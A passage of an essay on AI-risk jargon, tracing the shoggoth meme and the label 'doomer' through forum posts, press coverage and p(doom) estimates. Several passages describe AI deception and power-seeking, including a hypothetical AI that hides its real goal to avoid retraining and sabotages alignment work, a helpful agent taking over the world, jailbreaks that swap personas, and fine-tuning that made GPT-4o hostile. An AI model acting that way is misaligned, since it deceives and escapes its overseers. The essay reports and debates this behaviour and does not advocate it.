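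Fine-tuning removes most of the forum chatter, and RLHF mainly changes which of two assistant-like replies is more likely. Neither stage reduces any reply's probability to zero, since e^(r/β) is always positive. The complaining user still appears about once in 300 tries. A new prompt also changes the probabilities that RLHF adjusts. If the user asks for a sitcom scene in which a lazy landlord answers the question, the advice to leave the battery out may become the most natural line.

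Anthrupad's picture has the proportions right, because most of the training text is used in the first stage. The "cherry" comes from a 2016 talk in which Yann LeCun argued for unsupervised learning by comparing it to a cake, with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. His connection to the drawing is unexpected, since his p(doom) is very low.

The mask is misleading because it suggests that the original model remains intact underneath. Fine-tuning and RLHF usually alter the same parameters that pretraining set. The developer may keep a copy of the base model, but the deployed assistant doesn't contain it. The cherry would also need to be larger now, because developers use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023. Lambert tells his students that the meme has become less about RLHF and more about how little anyone understands these models.

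### What is behind the mask

Many people who see the drawing conclude that the monster is the model's true self and the polite assistant is an act. Janus's essay "Simulators", published on LessWrong three months before Tetraspace posted the drawing, gives a different account of the base model. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander made the essay famous with *Janus Simulators*, a post on Astral Codex Ten that discusses the two monsters under the headings "The Maskless Shoggoth On The Left" and "The Masked Shoggoth On The Right".

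Alexander explains that early writers on AI risk expected a powerful AI to be an agent with its own goal, a genie that follows orders, or an oracle that answers questions. Janus thought GPT was instead a simulator, which produces text in roughly the way the laws of physics determine events. The laws of physics govern a murderer's movements but have no murderous intent, and GPT can likewise write Darth Vader's threats without sharing his aims. It can also write a character who says he likes the user. Neither the character nor GPT is exactly lying, since GPT has only predicted what such a character would say.

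Alexander had assumed that RLHF turned the simulator into something else, perhaps a proper oracle. He changed his mind after reading a suggestion that ChatGPT was still a simulator, but now always simulated the same character, the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. Training that punishes bad characters and rewards good ones produces a model that sticks to good ones. When the assistant says it is a language model, the statement is true, but it is still part of the role. If the trainers had rewarded it for saying it was Darth Vader, it would say that instead.

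On this account, the mask may be more dangerous than the monster. Astral Codex Ten considers the view that a pure simulator is harmless because it has no goals, but one that reliably plays an agent could do whatever that agent would do. A very capable character whose goal is to be helpful might take over the world to help people more efficiently, including people who don't want help. Alexander wasn't sure that the simulator theory gave safety researchers anything they couldn't get by thinking about agents directly. He also expected text predictors to remain passive however good they became. That may be right about the predictor itself, but developers now connect models to tools that can act on the world, so the character matters a great deal.

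He ends by speculating, half apologetically, that babies start out as prediction engines and that their parents reward and punish them until they convincingly play a pleasing character. He calls his own character "Scott". If people are like this too, a friendly manner that comes from training is weak evidence about whether there is a monster behind it.

In March 2023 a LessWrong user, Robert_AIZI, asked why everyone assumed there was a real shoggoth, and suggested that the model might be just a pile of masks. One reply, which Lambert repeats to his students, was that the shoggoth was masks all the way down, and that this was why it had so many eyes. Gwern, a long-standing writer on AI, replied that masks don't compute anything, so something else has to do the acting. He added that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, often work by swapping one persona for another.

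Gwern is surely right that all the characters depend on a common mechanism. That doesn't settle whether the mechanism has a personality, since training could build consistent tendencies into it. Lambert distinguishes three possibilities: later training may conceal a stable agent, select one of many characters already in the model, or construct a new character in a system that had no single self. He thinks selection is closest to how his course describes the process.

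The three ideas lead to somewhat different predictions. If training conceals an agent, very different jailbreaks should reveal the same goals. If it selects a character, the output should depend heavily on the prompt used to get past the assistant. If it constructs a character, that character might have habits that nobody in the training text had. Strange output alone does very little to show which idea is right. In early 2023 two researchers found "glitch tokens", odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that made models respond bizarrely, and people enjoyed treating these responses as glimpses of the shoggoth. The responses show that the assistant character broke down, but not that anything else took over.

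On 27 June 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* printed an alarming opinion piece about the hidden monster by Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the company AE Studio. Bownds (2025) reposted the text in *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*. Berg and Rosenblatt wrote that some researchers call language models Shoggoths, that developers "paint a friendly face" on them, and that the paint comes off easily. Their evidence was that a little extra training on insecure code had made OpenAI's GPT-4o produce hateful and power-hungry answers. They ended by warning that the Shoggoths were already in people's pockets, hospitals, classrooms and boardrooms.

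Berg and Rosenblatt also mention that OpenAI had found a "misaligned persona" in its models, which light fine-tuning could bring out. They describe OpenAI's remedy, more training, as makeup on a monster. But a persona is a character, so OpenAI's term fits the idea that training selects a character better than the idea that it hides a monster. Berg and Rosenblatt's own report that the altered model was sometimes hostile, sometimes helpful and sometimes unwilling to engage also fits selection better, because a single hidden creature would presumably be more consistent. A model that a few pages of bad code can make vicious is still dangerous, whether or not the viciousness is its true self.

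Milička (2024), a linguist in Prague, objects to the shoggoth for another reason in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*. He separates the model, which he calls the substrate, from the characters it simulates. He thinks people should never treat the substrate as a person, though they may cautiously treat the characters as a bit like people. He grants that the shoggoth captures their shape-shifting and a certain inhumanness, but he thinks its purpose is to demean them and that its users are mainly groups who feel threatened by AI.

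Tetraspace's drawing isn't a very good target for this complaint. The monster in it is the base model, and Milička himself says that models can't be cold-hearted, just as atoms can't be hot, so it's hard to see how anyone could demean one. He also offers no count of who shares the image, and people who make soft toys of the monster don't seem to hate it. He is more convincing about the confusion between a model and its characters. When a chatbot produces something horrible, a person with the shoggoth in mind will attribute it to the creature underneath, although the user may only have called up a nastier character. Milička proposes that "language models can do this" means that somebody has found a character who can. "The model secretly wants this" could likewise be read as a claim about a character.

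### A badge and a teaching aid

Goujon and Ricci made the most systematic attempt to find out how people use the picture. They searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that combined "shoggoth" or a misspelling of it with terms such as "AI" or "RLHF". The search returned 2,520 posts from February 2014 to January 2024, and they kept 1,271 posts with 630 images after cleaning the data. They grouped the images by appearance, dated the changes, and read forum discussions, blogs and press articles.

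Goujon and Ricci found that the comparison is older than the meme. In June 2015 someone on Reddit posted a computer-generated picture of a slug-like animal covered in eyes. The picture turned out to come from DeepDream, a Google technique for visualising what a neural network has learned. A commenter asked whether it had created a shoggoth. For the next seven years people mostly used the word for AI images that looked slimy and had too many eyes. Tetraspace then applied it to the model itself rather than its output.

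Posts increased sharply from February 2023, stayed numerous for about five months and then declined. Goujon and Ricci think the meme had two uses in that period. The first was as a sign of membership, which they compare to the biblical shibboleth, a word one tribe used to identify members of another by their accent. The early drawings suited this use because they made no sense to anyone who didn't know what RLHF was. Enthusiasts put the creature on stickers, clothes, mugs and badges, and made soft toys and figurines of it. The meme's second use was as a teaching aid, especially after anthrupad added the labels.

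The best example of the drawing being used to teach is a thread Helen Toner posted in early March 2023. She worked at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and was on OpenAI's board at the time. She used anthrupad's monster to explain the three stages of training, and finished by explaining LeCun's cake. The thread got nearly 700,000 views. Four days later an anonymous user started the Know Your Meme page. Podcasts and blog posts about RLHF also used the picture.

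Goujon and Ricci believe the two uses fed each other, because insiders showed off the monster, outsiders asked about it, and insiders then had a reason to explain. This happened when the reporter noticed a shoggoth sticker on an executive's laptop and asked what it was. According to the excerpt that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted, the executive told him it was a popular visual metaphor for how a language model works. A sticker can do some good by prompting a question like that, whereas a listener who hears "foom" in the middle of a sentence has less chance to ask what it means.

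The study can't show that anyone learned anything, though, because the corpus has no record of what people thought before or after they saw the monster. The corpus also leaves out pictures that circulated without the word "shoggoth". Some of the images it includes had nothing to do with training. A sexist series about a "Shoggoth GF" presented girlfriends as sweet on the outside and manipulative within, and some very shy or neurodivergent people used the mask to represent the social behaviour they felt others demanded of them.

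### What outsiders made of it

On 22 February 2023 Elon Musk posted his own shoggoth, a greenish creature made with the image generator Midjourney, with a chatbot's stock phrases written across it. According to Know Your Meme, the post had 72,000 likes before he deleted it, more than a hundred times as many as the original drawing. Most people who liked it were presumably not interested in the stages of model training.

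Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* was the reporter with the sticker story, and his article of 30 May 2023 briefly interrupted the decline in posts. Earlier that year Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told him that it wanted to be free and alive, and a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". CNBC quotes him as saying that it was historically unusual for people to call their own creations Lovecraftian horrors, even as a joke.

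CNBC then asked S. T. Joshi, the leading authority on Lovecraft, about the comparison. Joshi said the word should have a small "s", because it is the name of a species and Lovecraft's manuscript has it that way. He thought Lovecraft would have been amused and grateful, but found that "the parallels are not very exact". Shoggoths are living tissue, not machines, and they never become cleverer than the Old Ones, whereas people fear that AI will become cleverer than its makers. Joshi allowed that the comparison had some point, because the slave revolts surely weakened the Old Ones' society. CNBC added that the Old Ones also had to fight rivals from outer space, and that monsters who try to overthrow their makers can hardly be indifferent to them.

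This last objection weakens Tetraspace's own explanation, which depends on indifference. The other objections matter less than they seem to, because a person can compare a model to a shoggoth for its shapelessness without claiming that the two are alike in every way. Joshi's comments also leave out the shoggoth's closest resemblance to a language model, which is that it speaks only in borrowed voices. But the story is a poor basis for predicting a takeover by superintelligent AI, because its shoggoths never became superintelligent.

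The political scientist Henry Farrell liked the monster but disliked what people inferred from it. In Programmable Mutter's *Kevin Roose's Shoggoth*, he describes Roose's excitable articles as both funny and frustrating to anyone who thinks language models can't have motives. He and Cosma Shalizi tried to give the shoggoth a different meaning in an essay published in *The Economist* in June 2023, and Farrell (2023) sets out the argument at greater length in *Shoggoths amongst us*.

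Farrell compares language models to markets, bureaucracies and democracies. A battery maker needs to know only what lithium costs, not how anyone mines it, because the price condenses a vast amount of knowledge that no single person has. Government categories condense the details of millions of lives, and opinion polls do something similar for democratic publics. All three systems let strangers cooperate on a huge scale. They have friendly faces, but look monstrous to someone who has just lost a job or got stuck in an official procedure. Because a language model condenses human writing in much the same way, Farrell is happy to call it a shoggoth, provided that markets, bureaucracies and democracies are shoggoths too.

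He concludes from this that people can stop worrying about the Singularity. In his view, the real one began with industrialisation, and machine learning will no more rise up in anger than markets and bureaucracies have. He thinks such fears reveal more about the people who have them than about the world. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that takes a similar view, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

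The comparison with markets is illuminating, but it supports the conclusion poorly. Markets can ruin people without malice, and they are hard to switch off. Somebody who fears an indifferent AI could agree with nearly everything Farrell writes about markets and become more worried. Chatbots also differ from prices because they can simulate characters. Milička too thinks the model on its own has no agency, but he says the characters it simulates can have some once they get direct access to computers or the internet.

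The economist Brad DeLong revived Farrell's version in September 2025 in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (DeLong, 2025), which discusses large institutions as slow AIs and recalls Kafka's castle and the factory worker in Chaplin's *Modern Times*. Elsewhere the word has become a casual name for a language model. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* is an essay on how to write for AI readers, and it suggests that flattering them might help. In May 2026 UnHerd (2026) called the shoggoth the "memetic mascot" of these systems and said it was popular because they are uncanny black boxes.

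### Candid engineers or horror fans

An outsider who learns that people in AI put a Lovecraft monster on their laptops could conclude that the people who build these systems admit they don't understand them. The outsider could also conclude that they are horror fans who have started to believe the stories are real, which would do more to make AI-risk warnings sound like fiction.

Tetraspace, the *Times* article, Lambert's teaching slides and UnHerd all connect the monster to the difficulty of understanding language models. Farrell and Shalizi report Roose's view that it captures the "anxieties" of tech people, which at least suggests that they don't enjoy it purely as horror. There is much less evidence of devotion to Lovecraft, and many people who have never read him know what a tentacled monster looks like. Some of the images that Goujon and Ricci collected contain further references to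 his stories, but Tetraspace took the outline from a webcomic, and Joshi thought that AI's creators had partly misunderstood the creature.

"Candid" may still be too kind a word. Tetraspace posted the drawing as a Twitter user commenting on OpenAI's work, not as an OpenAI engineer. Engineers did adopt it later, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, was among those who discussed it publicly. *Folk stories are never facts* (2023) quotes a more cynical reading by the novelist Bruce Sterling. He called the masked shoggoth a shrewd political comment on an industry that can't understand its biggest and most powerful component. He wrote that the money is in making the mask cute, so that the public sees a pleasant interface instead of the monster. By this reading, a firm could acknowledge the monster among its staff while hiding it from the public.

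Some people meant the picture as a warning and worried that its silliness would hide this. Under the Know Your Meme entry, a commenter called jimrandomh predicted that most laypeople would take the meme as a joke and assume that the professionals weren't really afraid. He insisted that it was an "entirely unironic" attempt to show what these systems are, and that humanity was not on track to survive. In March 2023, Beff Jezos, an accelerationist (someone who wants AI development to go faster), asked "What if the real shoggoth was the doomers we made along the way?" in a post that appears further up the same page.

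## Doomer: a label for people who fear AI catastrophe

People who feared the end of oil were calling themselves doomers years before the word was applied to AI. By 2008 it was common on internet forums about peak oil, where members expected oil to run out and society to collapse. One self-described doomer ran a website that advised readers to adapt their homes for the apocalypse and to consider not having children. In September 2018 a cartoon called "Doomer" appeared on the message board 4chan. It showed a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying. A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the *New Yorker* that it was too late to avert a climate catastrophe, and the commentary on his essay brought the word to people who had never seen the cartoon. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked another gloomy work of the period for its "doomist framing",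 which he thought would lead to the same inaction as denial.

People were using the word about AI by March 2023, the month of Beff Jezos's joke about the shoggoth and the doomers. On 13 March Scott Alexander used it in the title of his Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) without explaining it, so he presumably expected his readers to know it. Somebody else probably used it earlier, but these two examples show that within four months of ChatGPT's release the word was familiar to both Alexander, who feared AI, and Jezos, who wanted more of it.

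The complaint changed as the label moved from climate to AI. Mann objected that climate doomers encouraged people to give up, whereas critics of AI doomers usually object that they want to do far too much.

### Who counts as a doomer

The people Ruby asked at a party used "doomer" for anyone who thinks extinction from AI is plausible, probable or inevitable. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes the same three views. Many AI researchers, engineers and policy analysts think extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifices, and so do some heads of AI companies, who signed a public statement on the risk. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent.

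If anyone who finds an AI catastrophe plausible is a doomer, then some of the people building the most powerful AI are doomers. Critics sometimes use the word this way. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, under "AI Panic Marketing" because he has repeatedly told interviewers that AI could go terribly wrong.

Other writers define the term much more narrowly. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post by a participant in the debate, uses "Doomer" for people whose p(doom) is often above 95 or even 99 per cent. They believe that a superintelligence may appear suddenly, that it would almost certainly destroy humanity, and that the only remedy is to stop the relevant research until someone works out how to make such a machine safe. The post names Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy as examples. Its author later added that people might also be doomers because they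 expect AGI very soon.

AISafety.info has also found the word used for views that don't involve extinction. Some people apply it to predictions that AI will put artists out of work, or even that AI is doomed to remain stupid. Others use it for anyone who dislikes new technology, which is confusing because many AI doomers are enthusiastic about technology other than AI.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI has proposed replacing the single word "doomer" with a scale. The table below applies his terms, as AISafety.info gives them, to the estimates that Alexander collected in March 2023.

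| Bensinger's term | p(doom) | Estimates on Alexander's list |
|---|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | below 2% | none |
| AGI-wary | about 2–20% | Scott Aaronson, computer scientist (2%); William MacAskill (3%); median machine-learning researcher in a survey (5–10%); Paul Christiano (10–20%) |
| AGI-alarmed | about 20–80% | average person working on AI alignment (30%); Alexander himself (33%); Eli Lifland, forecaster (35%); Holden Karnofsky, on a somewhat different question (50%) |
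| AGI-grim | above 80% | Yudkowsky (over 90%) |

The scale makes it harder to confuse Aaronson with Yudkowsky, and none of its labels implies that catastrophe is certain. But the "alarmed" band is wide enough to include both people who expect humanity to survive and people who don't. The scale can also miss a large change of mind. Robins (2026) explains in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* that his estimate had been 3.38 per cent a little over a year earlier, yet the scale classes him as "AGI-wary" at both figures.

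A bigger problem is that the scale still depends on p(doom), so it works only if everyone has the same disaster and deadline in mind.

### Scott Alexander as a test case

Alexander is a useful test case for these definitions because he has published several estimates and explained them. In the March 2023 post he put the chance of human extinction from AI at "probably around 33%", though he admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. In the title he treats being a doomer as a matter of degree, but in the text he describes discussing the argument with "the doomers", as if he were not one of them.

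Alexander was more hopeful than they were because he thought AIs that could help would arrive before one that could kill everyone. An AI that could secretly invent a weapon and kill everyone with it would have to be cleverer than any human genius. Before then, he reasoned, there would probably be AIs about as clever as Einstein that would help researchers. Researchers could set millions of these to work on defences against the weapons or on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

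The pessimists replied that some of the AIs helping to solve alignment might secretly have other goals. Alexander illustrates this with an AI trained to make cake that actually wants to make a peculiar crystal of sugar and fat. It knows that people would retrain it if it started making crystals, so it makes excellent cake and waits. If asked to solve alignment, such an AI would give a convincing but wrong solution. Alexander lists six questions on which the two sides differ, including how single-mindedly these intermediate AIs will pursue a goal and whether a solution to alignment would be easier to check than to find. Readers can't infer his answers from whether he is a doomer.

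He lowered the figure that July, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. A forecasting institute had brought together specialists in various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the superforecasters at about 0.4 per cent. Alexander thought some of their arguments were poor, but it bothered him to be so far from both groups, so he moved to 20–25 per cent. He joked that he couldn't make himself go any lower.

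Alexander published his most careful statement, *My AI Opinions*, on 11 June 2026. He defines a "point of no return" after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate people. He would raise that to 50 per cent if companies had only their normal commercial reasons to work on safety.

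So the range from one in five to one in three is accurate for his estimates of extinction. But in 2026 he adds a 30 per cent chance that, if AI doesn't eliminate humanity, something else permanently limits its future, such as a dictatorship armed with superintelligence or a nuclear war on the way there. His chance of a permanent catastrophe of either kind is therefore

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44.

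Setting a deadline lowers the estimate. Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, and a 50 per cent chance that the point of no return will follow within ten years of such AI. If those two delays are independent, his published figures imply a 5 to 10 per cent chance that by 2044 an AI will both want to kill everyone and be able to. With the same beliefs, he could truthfully give his p(doom) as 7, 20 or 44 per cent.

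| Definition of "doomer" | Is Alexander one? |
|---|---|
| Thinks extinction plausible enough to justify sacrifices | Yes, on every figure |
| Thinks extinction highly probable | No |
| Thinks extinction inevitable | No |
| Has a p(doom) above 80 per cent, as Ruby first assumed | No |
| Belongs to the camp that is often above 95 per cent and wants the research stopped | No |
| "AGI-alarmed" or worse on Bensinger's scale | Yes at 33 per cent, borderline at 20 |

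He is clearly a doomer only in the broad sense that also covers some heads of AI companies. A hostile writer who calls him a doomer may be correct in that sense, but will mislead readers who think doomers expect AI to kill them.

### How people use the label in an argument

The label "doomer" conflates how likely people think catastrophe is with what they think should be done about it. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent may want a worldwide halt, since 5 per cent of eight billion people is 400 million, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent may work for an AI company because they think somebody will build the technology anyway and it had better be somebody careful. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who expected misaligned AI to destroy humanity still thought it critically important to build superintelligence eventually. Bensinger therefore suggested separate words, including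 "AGI variabilists" and "AGI eventualists", for people's views on whether and when to build AGI.

Ruby's main worry was that the word turns a belief into an identity. "Given the evidence I have seen, I think this is likely" becomes "I am a doomer", and other people become non-doomers. Ruby had lately heard "foomer" as well. Ruby quotes the investor Paul Graham, who thinks people can never argue fruitfully about something that has become part of their identity. Alexander cut his estimate by about a third after the forecasting tournament showed him that well-informed people disagreed with him. Such a revision is harder for someone who identifies with a side.

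It isn't clear how much the word itself contributes to this. A commenter under Ruby's post blamed social media, where people write for their own followers, and expected that dropping "doomer" would make a negligible difference. Another imagined critics replying that the worriers had started it by calling them "AI Risk Deniers". When asked whether anyone had really done that, the commenter vaguely remembered a meme but could not find it. Elsewhere on the forum, people discussed what to call those who dismiss the risk, ideally a name as short and catchy as "doomer" and no ruder. The objection to "denier" was that the case for AI doom leaves far more room for reasonable doubt than the case for climate change.

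Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in an online debate that has begun to turn tribal. That seems fair, although accelerationists, unlike most doomers, gladly adopted their name.

The label also makes it easy to discuss the people and forget what they said. In early November 2023, the week after President Biden issued an executive order on AI, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* accepted that the doomers might be sincere but warned that others were exploiting them. CMSWire's version of the article quotes Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who thought that frightening people into heavy regulation could help big technology companies because only they could afford to comply. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, went further and accused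 some large companies of creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open-source AI.

Tan and Ng may both be right, and lawmakers should ask who would gain from a new rule. But the danger could still be real, because a company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one. The article also argues that the doomers' fears are poorly supported, so its case doesn't rest entirely on motives. But a reader who has just been told that doomers are the dupes of big business is unlikely to consider their reasons patiently.

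*Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post, adds that a group name lets critics dismiss all "doomers" as soon as one of them makes a bad argument. This is more unfair because they don't all believe the same things. In the comments on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, two people who took the problem seriously disagreed about how well the work was going. One doubted that the last ten years of research had completed even a tenth of the work needed to make AI safe. The other thought researchers might be on course to finish within a century if all other technology stopped advancing.

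### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The label's best-known political user is David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI in November 2025. According to Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), an article in Fortune, Sacks wrote on X that month that Americans' distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective-altruist billionaires had funded with a billion dollars.

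Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a pause in its development. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her count they have spent over a billion dollars on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, has given by far the most. She concludes that the movement is "a top down one".

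If a hundred organisations warn about AI and one donor pays for most of them, an official shouldn't count their warnings as a hundred independent judgements. But the billion dollars covers study of the risk as well as campaigning, and Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy funds technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported non-partisan work to manage the risks of AI and realise its huge benefits.

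Sacks argued that the money had changed people's minds, citing a survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI more beneficial than harmful. The survey doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires' campaign is about. If he is right, a campaign about godlike machines is an unlikely explanation for their distrust. Adelstein also pointed out that rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against it.

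Sacks cited the same figures at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026. Bove's *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (2026), also in Fortune, reports that he feared a "fit of pessimism" and a "self-inflicted injury". He complained about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to temporarily stop building data centres, and said that with 1,200 different state AI laws America might "lose the AI race". He also said that optimism about AI was much lower in Western countries generally. A survey alone cannot show whether American donors caused that wider pessimism.

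The phrase "AI doomer mindset" in that article is Fortune's own. The article defines it as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually do humanity more harm than good, and may even cause society to collapse. This falls far short of extinction. Somebody who merely thinks that job losses from unregulated AI will outweigh its benefits could qualify. Alexander also fits the definition, though he thinks humanity will probably survive. He put the chance of elimination at 50 per cent if companies followed only their normal incentives. He also gave a 30 per cent chance of some other permanent disaster if humanity survives. Together these make 65 per cent, assuming that the second figure would be the same under those incentives.

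Sacks had also declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. Both remarks came when many people were disappointed by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called the remarks "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about AI, answered more usefully that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". If AGI doesn't arrive by a predicted date, that forecast was wrong, but one disappointing product does little to refute the claim that AGI will be dangerous whenever it arrives.

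### Reporters who use the word without contempt

Journalists also use "doomer" for people they take seriously. The subtitle of Wong's (2025) Atlantic article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, describes the industry's apocalyptic voices as more panicked and "harder to dismiss", though the headline alone might lead a reader to expect mockery.

Russell's reply comes from an article Garrison Lovely wrote for MIT Technology Review later that year and introduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or promote AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field. Most now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before, but were still alarmed about it. Lovely notes near the beginning that many so-called doomers would rather be called AI safety advocates, but he calls them doomers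 for the rest of the article.

His choice is understandable, since "advocates for AI safety" is four syllables longer than "AI doomers" and much duller in a headline. Lovely's article also lets his interviewees explain themselves at length in their own words, which shows that the label needn't prevent a fair hearing. The article can't show what readers thought of the interviewees, or whether some read only the title.

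### The case for keeping the word

Defenders of "doomer" first point out that people know roughly what it means. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a forum post, uses it without evident malice for one side in a three-sided argument. The Doomers include Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares. The Realists, such as Melanie Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, worry about the harm AI does now and think claims about its power are exaggerated. The Boosters, such as Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen, want to press ahead with AI. Doomers and Realists are on the same side about whether governments will regulate too much or too little, but they disagree about whether anything like AGI will arrive within five years. An audience that has no names for the sides will find these disagreements hard to follow.

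Some insiders use the word in much the same way. A LessWrong user reported that it was common at Open Philanthropy and at Constellation, an office for AI-safety researchers in Berkeley, often without meaning to insult anyone. Another used it for a cluster of beliefs associated with MIRI and said that "AI pessimist" described only one of them.

The bluntest defence of the label came from a critic who replied to Ruby's post that the group should find itself a name. The critic wrote that its members were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a significant political programme, so others were bound to talk about them and needed something to call them. They used to be the "AI safety community", but Yudkowsky had come to think that this name now belonged to people with different aims. That left critics to choose between "AI safety", which was inaccurate, and "doomer", which was rude. This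 critic chose "doomer" and promised to switch as soon as the group agreed on an alternative.

This is a reasonable answer to anyone who objects to "doomer" without offering an alternative, but the dilemma may be less strict than the critic made it. Another commenter replied that the people Yudkowsky had in mind generally went by "AI ethics", which would leave "AI safety" free. Lovely's interviewees apparently still think of "AI safety" as their term. But the term is vague, since it also covers work such as stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice. That may be why a critic who wants to talk about extinction uses the ruder "doomer".

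### Attempts to avoid, replace or adopt it

Ruby's post is the main attempt to persuade people to stop saying "doomer", though Ruby was careful to offer reasons rather than an instruction. Ruby suggests saying what one means, such as "people who assign 80+% to Doom". Ruby admits that this is longer but thinks the length may be an advantage, since it discourages people from discussing each other instead of the evidence. When a commenter asked why Ruby was posting this on LessWrong when the offenders were on Twitter, Ruby replied that it was meant for acquaintances who had picked up the word innocently. The post may have influenced some of them, but Sacks, The Atlantic and MIT Technology Review were all using "doomer" in 2025.

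For people who insist on a short name, Ruby proposed "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome is quite likely and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks it is likely enough to worry about. Critics soon found problems with "AI pessimist". It would group Gebru with Yudkowsky because she is very pessimistic about AI, even though she is scathing about the idea that it will kill everyone. "AI optimist" is just as unclear. One forum user counted as an AI optimist because he thought governments could well agree on a treaty against superintelligence. He observed that people who expect AI to wipe out humanity, and look forward to it, are also optimists.

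Yudkowsky's own substitute was "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is clearly distinct from campaigns against biased software but nearly impossible to say aloud. Nevin Freeman also looked for an alternative and settled on "AI prepper". A commenter who mentioned his choice was unenthusiastic, and the word is associated with stockpiling food, much as the peak-oil doomers were. According to AISafety.info, no alternative has gained traction, including Bensinger's scale.

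*Stop talking about p(doom)* criticizes the use of p(doom), the number that often accompanies the label. Its author thinks p(doom) has become a password. Worried people are delighted when somebody powerful says it, and some use a high figure to start conversations or to show that they belong. Opponents answer with "doomer", which is far catchier than any philosophical argument. The author recommends naming the exact event when talking to people who understand probability, and telling everyone else something like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

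An example in the comments shows why naming the event matters. Alice says that her p(doom) is 90 per cent, meaning that people will probably lose control of their future to AI. Bob says that his is 5 per cent, meaning that AI will probably not kill everyone. Bob also thinks it 95 per cent likely that people will lose control, but he considers this worth accepting. Alice concludes that Bob is optimistic about the outcome she fears, when he thinks it more likely than she does.

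Others doubted that dropping the number would help. One reader thought that believing AI might kill everyone was a thousand times stronger as a tribal marker than any notation, and a much easier target. They also predicted that people would respond to "it's risky" by saying that every technology is risky and we are still here, and then somebody would have to bring up probabilities anyway. The author answered that people attend to familiar phrases more than to ideas, and that someone who would never accept the name "doomer" might still agree that AI is dangerous.

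The advice has had mixed success. In August 2026 Robins was still publishing his p(doom), to two decimal places. Alexander's list from that June contains many probabilities but not a single p(doom). He defines each event and gives it its own probability, as the post recommends for readers who can follow it.

A few people have accepted the label instead. Reappropriation, in which a group adopts a hostile name as its own, may weaken an insult, and psychologists have tested this with other labels. "Doomer" has already been reappropriated once. In January 2020 a "doomer girl" joined the cartoon man on 4chan, and women on other sites soon adopted her as their own. Ruby thought AI doomers might reclaim the word too, as rationalists may have done with "Rats", a nickname that no longer bothers them much. Ruby still disliked the prospect, because a friendly label would make the belief part of a person's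 identity just as an unfriendly one does.

The clearest adopter of the label is Liron Shapira, who runs a programme and newsletter called Doom Debates and describes himself as an AI doomer. Robins, who debated him at the Manifest conference, says Shapira puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 50 per cent. That would make him "AGI-alarmed" on Bensinger's scale, in the same band as Alexander. His estimate is also far too low to place him in the camp that *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* calls Doomers.

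## What experiments show about jargon, nicknames and labels

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests "foom", "shoggoth" or "doomer" on the public or on policymakers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that March, notes that little work has examined whether AI-risk arguments change people's minds. In other experiments, researchers have varied the description of a danger, the number of technical words in a text, the name of a cause, or who is using an insult. Their results provide indirect evidence about the three terms.

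### Experiments on AI-risk wording

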